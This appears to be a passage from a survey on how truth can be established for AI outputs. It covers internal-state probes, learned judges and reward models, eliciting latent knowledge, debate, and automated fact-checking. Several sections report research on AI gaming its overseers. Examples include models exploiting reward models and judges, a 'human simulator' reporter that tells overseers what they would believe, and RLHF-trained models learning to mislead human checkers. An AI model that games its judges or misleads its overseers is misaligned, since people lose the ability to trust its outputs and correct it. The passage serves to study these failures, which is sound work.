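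sAwMIL differs from earlier probes in three ways. It examines the activity at every token, because the useful signal may appear before the end of the sentence. It trains separate detectors for true, false and neither, then combines their scores into probabilities. Finally, it uses a method called conformal prediction to return a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. If the set contains both "true" and "false", the classifier is unsure. This guarantee holds only if new statements resemble the ones used to set it up.

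Ordinary two-way probes often labelled the invented statements true or false with high confidence, even after Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave them a way to abstain. sAwMIL made fewer such mistakes and transferred better between subjects. The directions it learned for "true" and "false" were not opposites, so a weak signal for truth does not by itself indicate falsehood.

This is an improvement for anyone who wants a sorter that can abstain. But made-up names such as Staakess look odd, and the detector for "neither" may partly respond to unfamiliar names. Real but obscure places would make a better test, though it is hard to tell which of them a model has learned about. The statements were also very simple, each linking two things in a single English sentence.

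### Do probes add anything to the answers?

There is little reason to probe a model's internals if the probe only reveals what a user could learn from the model's answer and stated confidence.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used 50 labelled questions to find the average difference between a model's activity after right answers and after wrong ones. The direction of this difference detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model gave to the answer's words. They initially concluded that models contain more information about correctness than they use, but the revised version, retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

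Other recent work supports the revision. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with predictions based only on features of the prompt, such as the category of the question. The probes improved accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. The paper explains that this is unsurprising because an answer's correctness depends partly on the world, and the model need not represent it. Its activity must encode refusal, however, because the model itself determines whether it refuses a question.

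*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found a consistent but small benefit. Adding a model's internal activity to a detector that already used the model's output raised AUROC by 0.03 and 0.06 for two models on multiple-choice questions. On a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, the gains were below 0.005, partly because the detector was already close to perfect.

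A probe may also detect hard questions instead of wrong answers. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. On standard tests, the classifiers did about as well using a different model's activity as using the model's own. The team suspects this is because models tend to get the same questions right.

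*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling knowledge. Some hallucinations are easy to detect because they produce different internal activity from correct answers, but others produce almost the same activity. For example, a model asked where a physicist was born might recall a lot about her but name the city where she worked, and a probe that detects recall would accept that answer.

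The evidence is mixed. On factual questions without access to documents, the internal activity of three open models ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than their output probabilities did, with an average relative gap of 40%. Occasionally a model's activity ranked the right answer first even though the model failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. So models sometimes hold answers they don't give, but a probe can't reliably find them.

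### When a signal counts as a belief

A probe can be accurate without revealing what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. When the uncle expects a share to rise, the forecaster predicts that it will fall. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle and are accurate, but he doesn't believe them and keeps buying the wrong shares.

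Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal signal should meet before anyone calls it a belief. Each is a matter of degree, and the evidence so far is mixed:

- Accuracy: the signal should mostly be right about things the model is in a position to know. For simple facts in ordinary wording, it usually is.
- Coherence: it should respect logic, for example by treating a claim and its negation as opposites. Probes in the middle layers of recent models manage this for simple sentences.
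- Uniformity: the same signal should work across subjects. A general direction exists, but probes trained on a few subjects often miss it.
- Use: the model should rely on the signal when it decides what to write. Here the results conflict.

Researchers test the last condition by changing the model's activity along a direction and watching the output. Ying and colleagues did this with Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions. Most of the directions specific to one kind of truth helped, on average raising the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by about 5%, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The general direction may combine several signals that the model uses separately. If so, it could help a monitor even though the model doesn't use it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found clearer effects on simple statements. Changing activity along sAwMIL's "true" direction affected correct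 words more than random words.

These sensible conditions make the question of belief easier to test. For now, "belief" seems a fair description of how some models handle simple facts, but a doubtful one for claims they have to work out. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, because outsiders can't inspect the internal activity of the strongest models.

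### What a perfect readout would give

If somebody solved all these problems and built a probe that always revealed exactly what a model believes, the probe would be an excellent lie detector. For example, it would have exposed the customer service agents that knew what a customer was owed and denied it.

But it would not detect honest mistakes. If a model believed the myth about the brain, a perfect probe would label the myth true. The imaginary chatbot trained on church texts in 1543 would pass the test while placing the Earth at the centre of the universe, because it would be honest in Evans and colleagues' sense without being truthful.

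A real probe adds its own errors to the model's. If a model internally represents 90 per cent of claims correctly as true or false, and a probe reads that representation correctly 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, the probe labels 86 per cent of claims correctly (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10). Improving the probe could raise this to 90 per cent but no further.

Nobody could discover that 90 per cent from the probe alone. Somebody would have to check a sample of the model's judgements against the facts, just as Roxanne needs a measuring rod to check her fuel gauge. When people can't do that checking, getting a model to report what it has learned becomes the problem that AI safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Even a solution to that problem wouldn't recover facts the model never learned, such as a stranger's birthday.

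## Can a learned judge serve as the standard of truth?

A learned judge is a model trained on examples that people have labelled or rated, so that it can score how true or good another model's output is. Developers use learned judges more often than probes, which are meant to detect truth in a model's internal activity. A judge can assess almost any kind of text within seconds, whereas a proof checker can handle only formal proofs. Developers already use judges to train chatbots and grade tests, so errors in the judges' scores affect what many models learn to write.

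### Building a judge from ratings

The usual method starts with comparisons. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A judge called a reward model then gives each answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores to fit this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50 per cent. Adding 10 to every score would not change these predictions, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. A reward model's scores therefore have no natural cut-off between true and false, and the model will rank two answers even if both are false.

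Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The people who rated its training answers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even a model that copied one rater perfectly would often disagree with another.

A second kind of judge compares an answer with a reference answer. It doesn't need to know the subject well, but it has to recognise, for example, that "a half" and "0.5" mean the same thing. A third kind gets only instructions, such as "mark this essay for accuracy", and relies on whatever it learned in training.

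Developers can use a judge's scores to filter answers or to train a model. To filter, they have the model write many answers and keep the one with the highest score. To train, they use the score as a reward and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A judge's mistake during training can change how the model answers everyone, while a mistake during filtering affects one answer.

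### Errors in the answer key

Random errors in the labels do little harm. Suppose labellers get 20 per cent of claims wrong at random. A judge trained on enough examples will assign true claims of a familiar kind an 80 per cent chance of being labelled "true", and false ones a 20 per cent chance. If it counts a claim as true whenever that chance is above 50 per cent, it will sort all these claims correctly.

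Errors are much worse when labellers share them. If every labeller believes that people use only 10% of their brains, they will all label the claim true, and the judge will learn the myth with full confidence. Tests marked by the same labellers won't reveal the error.

Specialists also make mistakes in their answer keys. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Experts in each area supplied the problems and solutions, and a typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. At first the team thought GPT-6 Astra had got several wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

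Even the remaining miss isn't clear-cut, because the expected answer depended on a loose reading of the question. The problem was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and none of the agents found the expected answer.

Training a model with the original key would have penalised correct physics answers. The experts corrected their key because a strong model's answers differed from it, but this comparison can't reveal errors that the model and the key share. A shared error is unlikely when the answer is a long decimal number, though it could happen if both relied on the same faulty formula. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes the key a little less independent of the model.

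Chandra and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge because they thought it would add another source of error. Physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways, so someone or something would have to work out whether two formulas match. The team therefore had agents calculate numbers instead of giving formulas. For example, a problem that had asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light now asks for the rate at two particular masses. Even so, two of the problems left some conventions open, so the answer key has to accept more than one answer to them.

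Mathematicians can't reduce a written proof to a number in this way. The graders for First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems in mathematics, treated a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix. Journals often use the same standard. But some proofs were borderline under this standard, which Scientific American calls a "somewhat murky threshold", so the final scores were slightly uncertain. A judge trained on these verdicts would learn which flaws the graders accepted as well as which arguments were valid.

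### The diamond in the vault

Even if every label is correct, the examples may not determine what the judge learns. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain this with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault.

The vault has a camera and complicated machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan for operating the machinery and predicts what the camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that end with the diamond on its pedestal. But they can't follow the more complicated plans, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. The predicted video would still show the diamond on its pedestal. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, since otherwise it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards.

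So the developers add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases where people can be sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both perform perfectly in this training.

The first, a "direct translator", finds the relevant facts in the predictor and puts them into human terms. For example, if the predictor represented what is at every point in space, the translator would look up where the diamond is and output whether that point is inside the vault. The second, a "human simulator", outputs what a person would conclude from the plan and the video.

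| Case | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| Training: a clumsy theft | Empty pedestal | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| Later: a theft with a hacked camera | Diamond | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

The two reporters have the same loss in training, and more cases of the first two kinds won't separate them. Developers can't just add cases of the third kind, because people would label them "safe". If the labels contain mistakes, the simulator fits them better, since it makes the same mistakes as the labelers.

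Just as a probe may detect what people believe instead of what is true, a judge of ordinary claims may have learned to recognise claims that a checker would accept instead of claims that are true. These two kinds of claim differ only where the checker would be wrong.

More cameras and more careful checkers would help people label harder cases correctly. But Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even when an AI system can find plans that fool every sensor, and they would rather not keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

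The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, later offered prizes for solutions. One idea that received an honourable mention in its *ELK prize results* compares two situations with identical video. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other somebody has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. A pure simulator would not earn this reward, but a reporter could also earn it by letting its answers depend on some irrelevant difference between the situations.

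Christiano and colleagues claim only that the training data doesn't rule out a human simulator, not that training will produce one. Direct translation might be easier to learn, since the predictor has already computed what happened and a simulator would also need a model of human reasoning. But a model trained on most of the internet may already be very good at predicting what people believe.

There is some evidence that models can be more accurate than the labels they are trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 was clearly more accurate than the weaker model, so it hadn't just learned to copy that model's mistakes. It improved much less on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does. The experiment is encouraging, but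 a weak model's errors may be easier for a stronger model to avoid learning than the errors people make about things they can't observe.

### How selection finds the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge passes 1 per cent of false answers. If a system writes 500 variants of a false answer, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

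Suppose a judge passes one false answer in 100, its errors are independent, and a system writes 500 false variants of an answer. On average, five will pass. Improving the judge so that it passes only one false answer in 10,000 lowers the chance that any of them pass to about 5 per cent, but the chance rises to 95 per cent if the system writes 30,000 variants. So we can't infer from a judge's error rate on ordinary answers how often it will be wrong about answers that a system has selected for their high scores.

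The judge's verdicts on real variants aren't independent. A judge that detects a false date may detect it in all 500 versions, making the extra attempts useless. But if a phrase misleads the judge, the system can use that phrase every time.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as correct. They trained smaller judges on those scores, then optimised a language model for a smaller judge's score. The large model's scores for the language model's outputs rose at first but eventually fell, while the smaller judge's scores kept rising.

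When the system picks the best of *n* answers, they found that the true score is roughly

*d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers away from what the model would normally write. The constant *α* reflects how useful the judge is at the start, and *β* reflects how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. The table uses invented values, *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25.

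| Answers to choose from | *d* | True score of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

With these values, selection helps until there are about 150 answers to choose from, then starts to do harm. Someone who could see only the judge's scores wouldn't notice the turning point. Gao and colleagues found that larger judges and more ratings led to better results, so the problem is partly one of scale.

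Judges that are given the right answer can also fail. Yulai Zhao and colleagues discovered this when a training run went wrong, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). The model they were training had stopped solving problems and was writing only short openings such as "Thought process:". The judge was supposed to compare each answer with a reference, but it kept marking these openings as correct. Other judges, including GPT-4o, sometimes accepted a single colon. The team trained a new judge on thousands of examples of empty answers, and it rejected nearly all such answers. They could make this repair because a person reading the output could see at once that it contained no answer.

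Mistakes are harder to see when a model has been trained to satisfy human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had people check a model's answers under a time limit, before and after the model was trained on human feedback. After training, the share of wrong answers that the checkers accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming tasks. The model hadn't become any better at the tasks, but it had learned to write more convincing arguments for wrong answers and to write programs whose bugs were harder to find.

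The problem seems to persist in newer models, although developers have learned a lot since these experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing "what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, not an experimental result, but it is what one would expect from a model trained too hard against AI graders.

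Developers can limit the damage by stopping training early, penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, or retraining the judge on its latest mistakes. Retraining the judge works best when somebody can recognise the mistakes, so it needs a continuing supply of correct labels from outside the judge.

### Judging where nobody has the answers

To measure a judge's accuracy, somebody has to compare its verdicts with the right answers. Most of the Erdős solutions that Google DeepMind's mathematics agent accepted were flawed, and most of the newer models' Lean translations that GPT-5.2 rejected were sound. People could identify both judges' errors because they had another way to establish what was correct.

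For some questions, such as which of two research projects is more worth doing, judgement is the only standard available. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can make this judgement about AI safety research. They used human judgement as ground truth because they had no alternative, and looked for cases where the humans agreed.

They built the test in several steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions.
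2. Ten safety researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. The team kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

At first, one researcher's preference between proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion helped, partly because some disagreements came from misreading a proposal. On the final 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time.

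The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about nineteen times out of twenty, so most of the models did no better than chance. Those models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest at other tasks.

Developers could fix some of the models' failures. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although their instructions, like the researchers', told them not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%, which is one reason Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

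When Baig and colleagues showed models some of the researchers' earlier choices, the models' explanations often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tends to like. This is a small example of the diamond problem, because such a rule might raise a model's score on the test by helping it predict the researcher's choices without judging the research.

The labels are a bigger difficulty. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is better, and that the labels and the other researchers are equally accurate and err independently. Then 77% agreement means that each is right about 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). But if researchers favor the same fashionable kinds of project, they could agree 77% of the time and be right far less often. The test can't distinguish these possibilities, and a model would lose points for correctly choosing a proposal that the labels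 had marked as worse because it was unfashionable.

The researchers also worked fast, with 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion, since Fable 5 wrote little before answering and couldn't search the web.

Carrying out both proposals in each pair would give better evidence of which project was worth more, but it would take months of work. For forecasts and disputed scientific results, developers can save the judge's verdicts and score them once the outcome is known. This measures the judge's accuracy, but only on questions that somebody has since answered. Asking the judge to confirm its own verdicts in the meantime would not provide an independent check.

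### When checking is easier than producing

None of this would matter much if judges only had easy tasks, and checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is right.

Developers take advantage of this by training models with "verifiable rewards", which come from a fixed check instead of a learned judge. The check might compare a final number with the right one, run a program on a set of tests, or pass a proof to Lean. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero in 2025, it used rule-based checks instead of a learned reward model because it had found that models could exploit learned ones in large-scale training. This approach has been very successful in mathematics and programming.

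A fixed check still verifies only what it covers. A program can pass every test by storing the expected outputs, and a student can reach the right number through two errors that cancel out. And for many claims, checking isn't easier. A judge can confirm that a report contains a mistake by seeing that mistake, but must examine the whole report to confirm that it contains none. Likewise, no quick check can confirm that a drug has no serious side effects.

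Rubrics extend this approach to subjects without a single right answer by splitting a large judgement into small ones. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), for example, has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. GPT-4.1 grades whether an answer meets each criterion, such as telling the user to seek emergency care. On the part of the test where OpenAI could compare them, GPT-4.1's grades matched physicians' grades about as well as physicians' grades matched one another.

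A rubric written by physicians makes the judge's job much easier and its mistakes easier to find, but it covers only what the physicians thought of. An answer that contains a made-up drug interaction may lose no points if no criterion mentions it. If the physicians share a mistaken belief, the rubric will reward answers that repeat it.

Models can also help people do the checking. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to point out bugs in code. CriticGPT found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT made fewer false reports than it did alone. The method works well for bugs because a reviewer can look at the line of code and see whether the report is right.

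### Debate

Debate applies the same idea to questions that are too large for a judge to check in full. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

A board game illustrates the theoretical argument for debate. Suppose someone claims that White can force a win within 40 moves. There are too many lines of play for the judge to check, but one debater can choose White's moves and the other Black's, so that the judge only has to look at the final position. If the claim is true, a perfect player can always win as White within 40 moves, and if it is false, a perfect player can always prevent that. With perfect debaters, the judge can therefore learn whether the claim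 is true from the result of a single game.

A judge who checks one written argument can settle problems in the class NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs. A judge of a debate can settle everything in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. The debate result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge judges the last step correctly.

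The best-known early trial with language models was *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues. The debaters could read a long story, and the judges answered questions about it without seeing it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. When the team selected debaters for being persuasive, the judges became more accurate, whereas Wen and colleagues' checkers became less accurate. The difference is probably partly due to each persuasive debater here facing an equally persuasive opponent.

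Software marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story, so the judges had some facts they could trust and didn't have to rely on persuasion alone. But in most disputes about medicine or history, nobody can provide a complete text and guarantee that it contains the answer.

Later trials found smaller benefits. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Judges did better with debate than when a single model argued for a randomly assigned answer. But debate clearly improved on the judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Results were mixed on mathematics and logic, where the debaters and the judge had the same information.

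Judges also bring their own beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to assess claims about COVID-19. People judged more accurately after hearing two AI advisers argue than after hearing only one, but those who started with mainstream views improved considerably more than sceptics did.

Debate has a more basic weakness, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can present an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step, perhaps because finding it would take more computing power than either side has. Each step looks fine to the judge, so the dishonest debater wins.

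Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability and doesn't have to find the faulty one. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it disputes, and the two repeat the process on that claim until they reach something the judge can check. An estimator that can't tell which of the 1,000 steps is faulty can slightly lower the probability it gives each one, which is enough to cast doubt on the conclusion (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

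They proved that this game rewards honesty under certain conditions. The most important condition is that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Many good arguments rest on several independent lines of evidence and probably meet this condition, but a long mathematical proof in which every step is essential does not.

Debate also can't supply information that neither side has. If two debaters learned medicine from the same journals, and those journals never reported a drug's side effects, the one arguing that the drug is dangerous will have nothing to cite, so a careful judge will side with the one who says it is safe.

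## Can outside evidence or agreement among sources take an oracle's place?

A system that searches the web or asks other systems might find the side effect that was missing from the debaters' medical journals. But it will also find a lot of nonsense, so it needs some way to decide which sources to believe.

### Checking a text claim by claim

An automated fact-checker usually works in three steps. Suppose a chatbot writes "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes in physics."

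1. The system splits the sentence into claims: Curie was born in Warsaw, she won two Nobel Prizes, and both of her prizes were in physics.
2. It searches for evidence on each claim and keeps the passages that look relevant.
3. A language model judges whether the passages support each claim, refute it or leave it open. Here it should accept the first two claims and reject the third, because Curie's 1911 prize was in chemistry.

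The CheckThat! lab, which organises competitions for these systems, uses a longer version. According to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), the system first picks out the claims worth checking and looks for existing fact-checks of them, and it ends by explaining its verdict.

Each step can go wrong. If a system judges the whole Curie sentence at once, strong evidence for two of its parts can outweigh the evidence against the third. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports this problem with a scientific claim, where good evidence about two proteins obscured the question of which way the causation ran. Splitting a sentence too finely also causes problems, because a fragment such as "both were in physics" means nothing on its own.

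The system also has to combine the verdicts on the parts into a verdict on the whole claim. In its test of fact-checking, *CREDENCE* gives a compound claim the verdict that most of its parts received. Under that rule, the Curie sentence would pass by two votes to one, even though its one false part makes the whole sentence false.

In the second step, the search can miss the one page that matters or return pages that only repeat the claim. Fetching more pages makes a miss less likely but makes the third step harder. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that models became less accurate as their input grew longer, and that their accuracy also depended on where the relevant evidence appeared in the input.

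If each of the three steps goes right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three go right only 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). Scores on real claims have been lower. In AVeriTeC, a competition that uses claims professional fact-checkers have investigated, a system gets credit only when it reaches the right verdict and finds good enough evidence for it. The 2025 winner, a team from the Czech Technical University in Prague, scored 33.17 per cent. The rules allowed only one modest graphics chip and about a minute per claim, so a system without those limits would probably do better.

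### Asking a chatbot

Most people ask a chatbot that can search the web instead of running a fact-checking pipeline. On X, they can tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, under a post.

*@Grok Is This True?* compared such verdicts with those of human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's bot 57.7%. But the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so even a procedure that was always right would have disagreed with some of them. The API versions of Grok agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

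The British charity Full Fact (2026) asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about fake images and false claims circulating online. In August it reported 39 major errors over five months, some of which the chatbots later corrected. The chatbots made some of the errors after Full Fact had already published an article correcting the claim. The count doesn't measure how often the chatbots err, and Full Fact deliberately chose difficult material.

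Full Fact's October follow-up, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, is more systematic. The team put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions. The most common faults were giving old figures as current ones and describing a rule that holds in one part of the United Kingdom as if it held in all four nations.

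Other tests have produced very different numbers, largely because the testers asked about different things:

- In January 2026 the ratings company NewsGuard tried ten false claims from the news on 11 chatbots, which repeated them more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).
- Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, as Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports.
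- NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions around false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

These figures don't establish a trend, because a chatbot may do well on propaganda that fact-checkers have already debunked and badly on a polling deadline that changed last week.

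### Supported by a source

A fact-checker labels a claim "supported" after comparing it with a text, so the claim can still be false if the text is wrong.

In 2025 somebody fabricated a Digi24 news report about Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, using AI to copy his voice. TechBriefly (2025) reports that six chatbots repeated the story as fact, and several cited websites of the Pravda network, which spreads Russian propaganda. Those citations were real and supported the claim, so a checker that compared the answers with their sources would have passed them.

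A source can also be honest but out of date. Al Jazeera reports that in a large study by European public broadcasters of AI answers about the news, ChatGPT named Francis as the sitting pope months after his death. Many genuine articles written before he died would support that answer.

More often, the source doesn't support the claim. The broadcasters found a significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had accuracy problems. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), 72% of Gemini's answers had some form of misattribution, which included giving no source, compared with 24% of ChatGPT's. Errors like these are the easiest to fix, because a program can open the cited page and compare it with the claim.

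Deciding which pages to believe is much harder. Veracity, a public tool from a team at the Université de Montréal and elsewhere, makes this judgment openly. It draws on what its language model learned in training, then searches for outside sources and weights them by credibility, so a major news agency counts for more than an obscure website. It returns a score from 0% to 100% with an explanation and a list of sources.

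IVADO's *Transparent AI to verify information* (2026) explains that the credibility ratings come from earlier research and stay fixed. In a demonstration in French, Wikipedia had the highest rating of the sources consulted, which the project's co-leader thought made little sense for that claim. Fixed ratings also don't change when a good newspaper gets a particular story wrong. Users can at least see the ratings and dispute them, which most chatbots don't allow.

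Another option is to let people choose the evidence beforehand. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, describes a test on claims rated by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact and concludes that a curated database is currently the most promising aid for language models. That is believable, but it means that curators do much of the sorting of true claims from false ones before the model starts. They also can't have covered a rumour that began this morning.

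### Letting claims and sources rate each other

Truth-discovery algorithms are designed to work without ratings from people. They rate each source by the claims it makes, rate each claim by the sources that make it, and repeat until the ratings stop changing. This is close to what coherentists recommend, since neither the claims nor the sources are treated as more basic.

Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu introduced one of the best known, TruthFinder, in 2007. A site's trustworthiness is the average confidence of its claims. If sites with trustworthiness *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on all make a claim, its basic confidence is

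1 − (1 − *t*₁)(1 − *t*₂)…

A claim made by two sites rated 0.9 and 0.8 therefore gets a confidence of 0.98. The full method adjusts this figure for related claims, and it gives each site's evidence less weight because sites often copy one another.

A simpler rule shows how the idea works. Suppose four websites name the capitals of three countries, and every site starts with the same trust rating. An answer's score is the share of the total trust held by the sites that give it. Each site's rating then becomes the average score of its answers.

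| Site | Australia | Turkey | Brazil | Rating after round 1 | Rating after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Canberra | Ankara | Brasília | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| B | Canberra | Ankara | Brasília | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| C | Canberra | Istanbul | Rio | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| D | Sydney | Ankara | Rio | 0.50 | 0.48 |

In round 1 every site has one vote. Canberra and Ankara each score 0.75, while Brasília and Rio tie at 0.5. Site A's rating is then (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5)/3, or 0.67. Sites C and D get 0.5 because each gave an answer that nobody else gave.

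In round 2 the votes count in proportion to these ratings. Brasília now has 1.33 of the total 2.33, a score of 0.57, and Rio falls to 0.43. The algorithm breaks the tie in favour of the right answer without being given any of the correct capitals. This worked because C and D made different mistakes on other questions, which lowered their ratings.

Now suppose three new sites copy everything from D. Sydney has four votes out of seven and Rio has five:

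| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for Sydney | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Score for Rio | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Rating of D and each copy | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Rating of A and of B | 0.52 | 0.49 |

The copies raise the scores of D's answers, the higher scores raise the ratings of D and its copies, and those ratings raise the scores again. Sites A and B, which got everything right, end up less trusted than the copies of D, which got two capitals wrong. A propaganda network that publishes one story on a hundred websites exploits this weakness.

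An algorithm can look for copying among sources. Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava pointed out in 2009 that shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared truths. Two good atlases will both show Canberra as Australia's capital, but if two atlases misspell the same village in the same way, one probably copied the other. The method works best on unusual mistakes. Many people believe that Sydney is the capital, so websites that share this error may have made it independently.

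Dong and colleagues at Google later applied truth discovery to much of the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). Programs had extracted 2.8 billion facts from web pages, and for each suspicious fact the algorithm had to determine whether the page was wrong or the program had misread it. If several programs found the same fact on a page, the page probably did state it. The team then estimated how trustworthy 119 million pages were.

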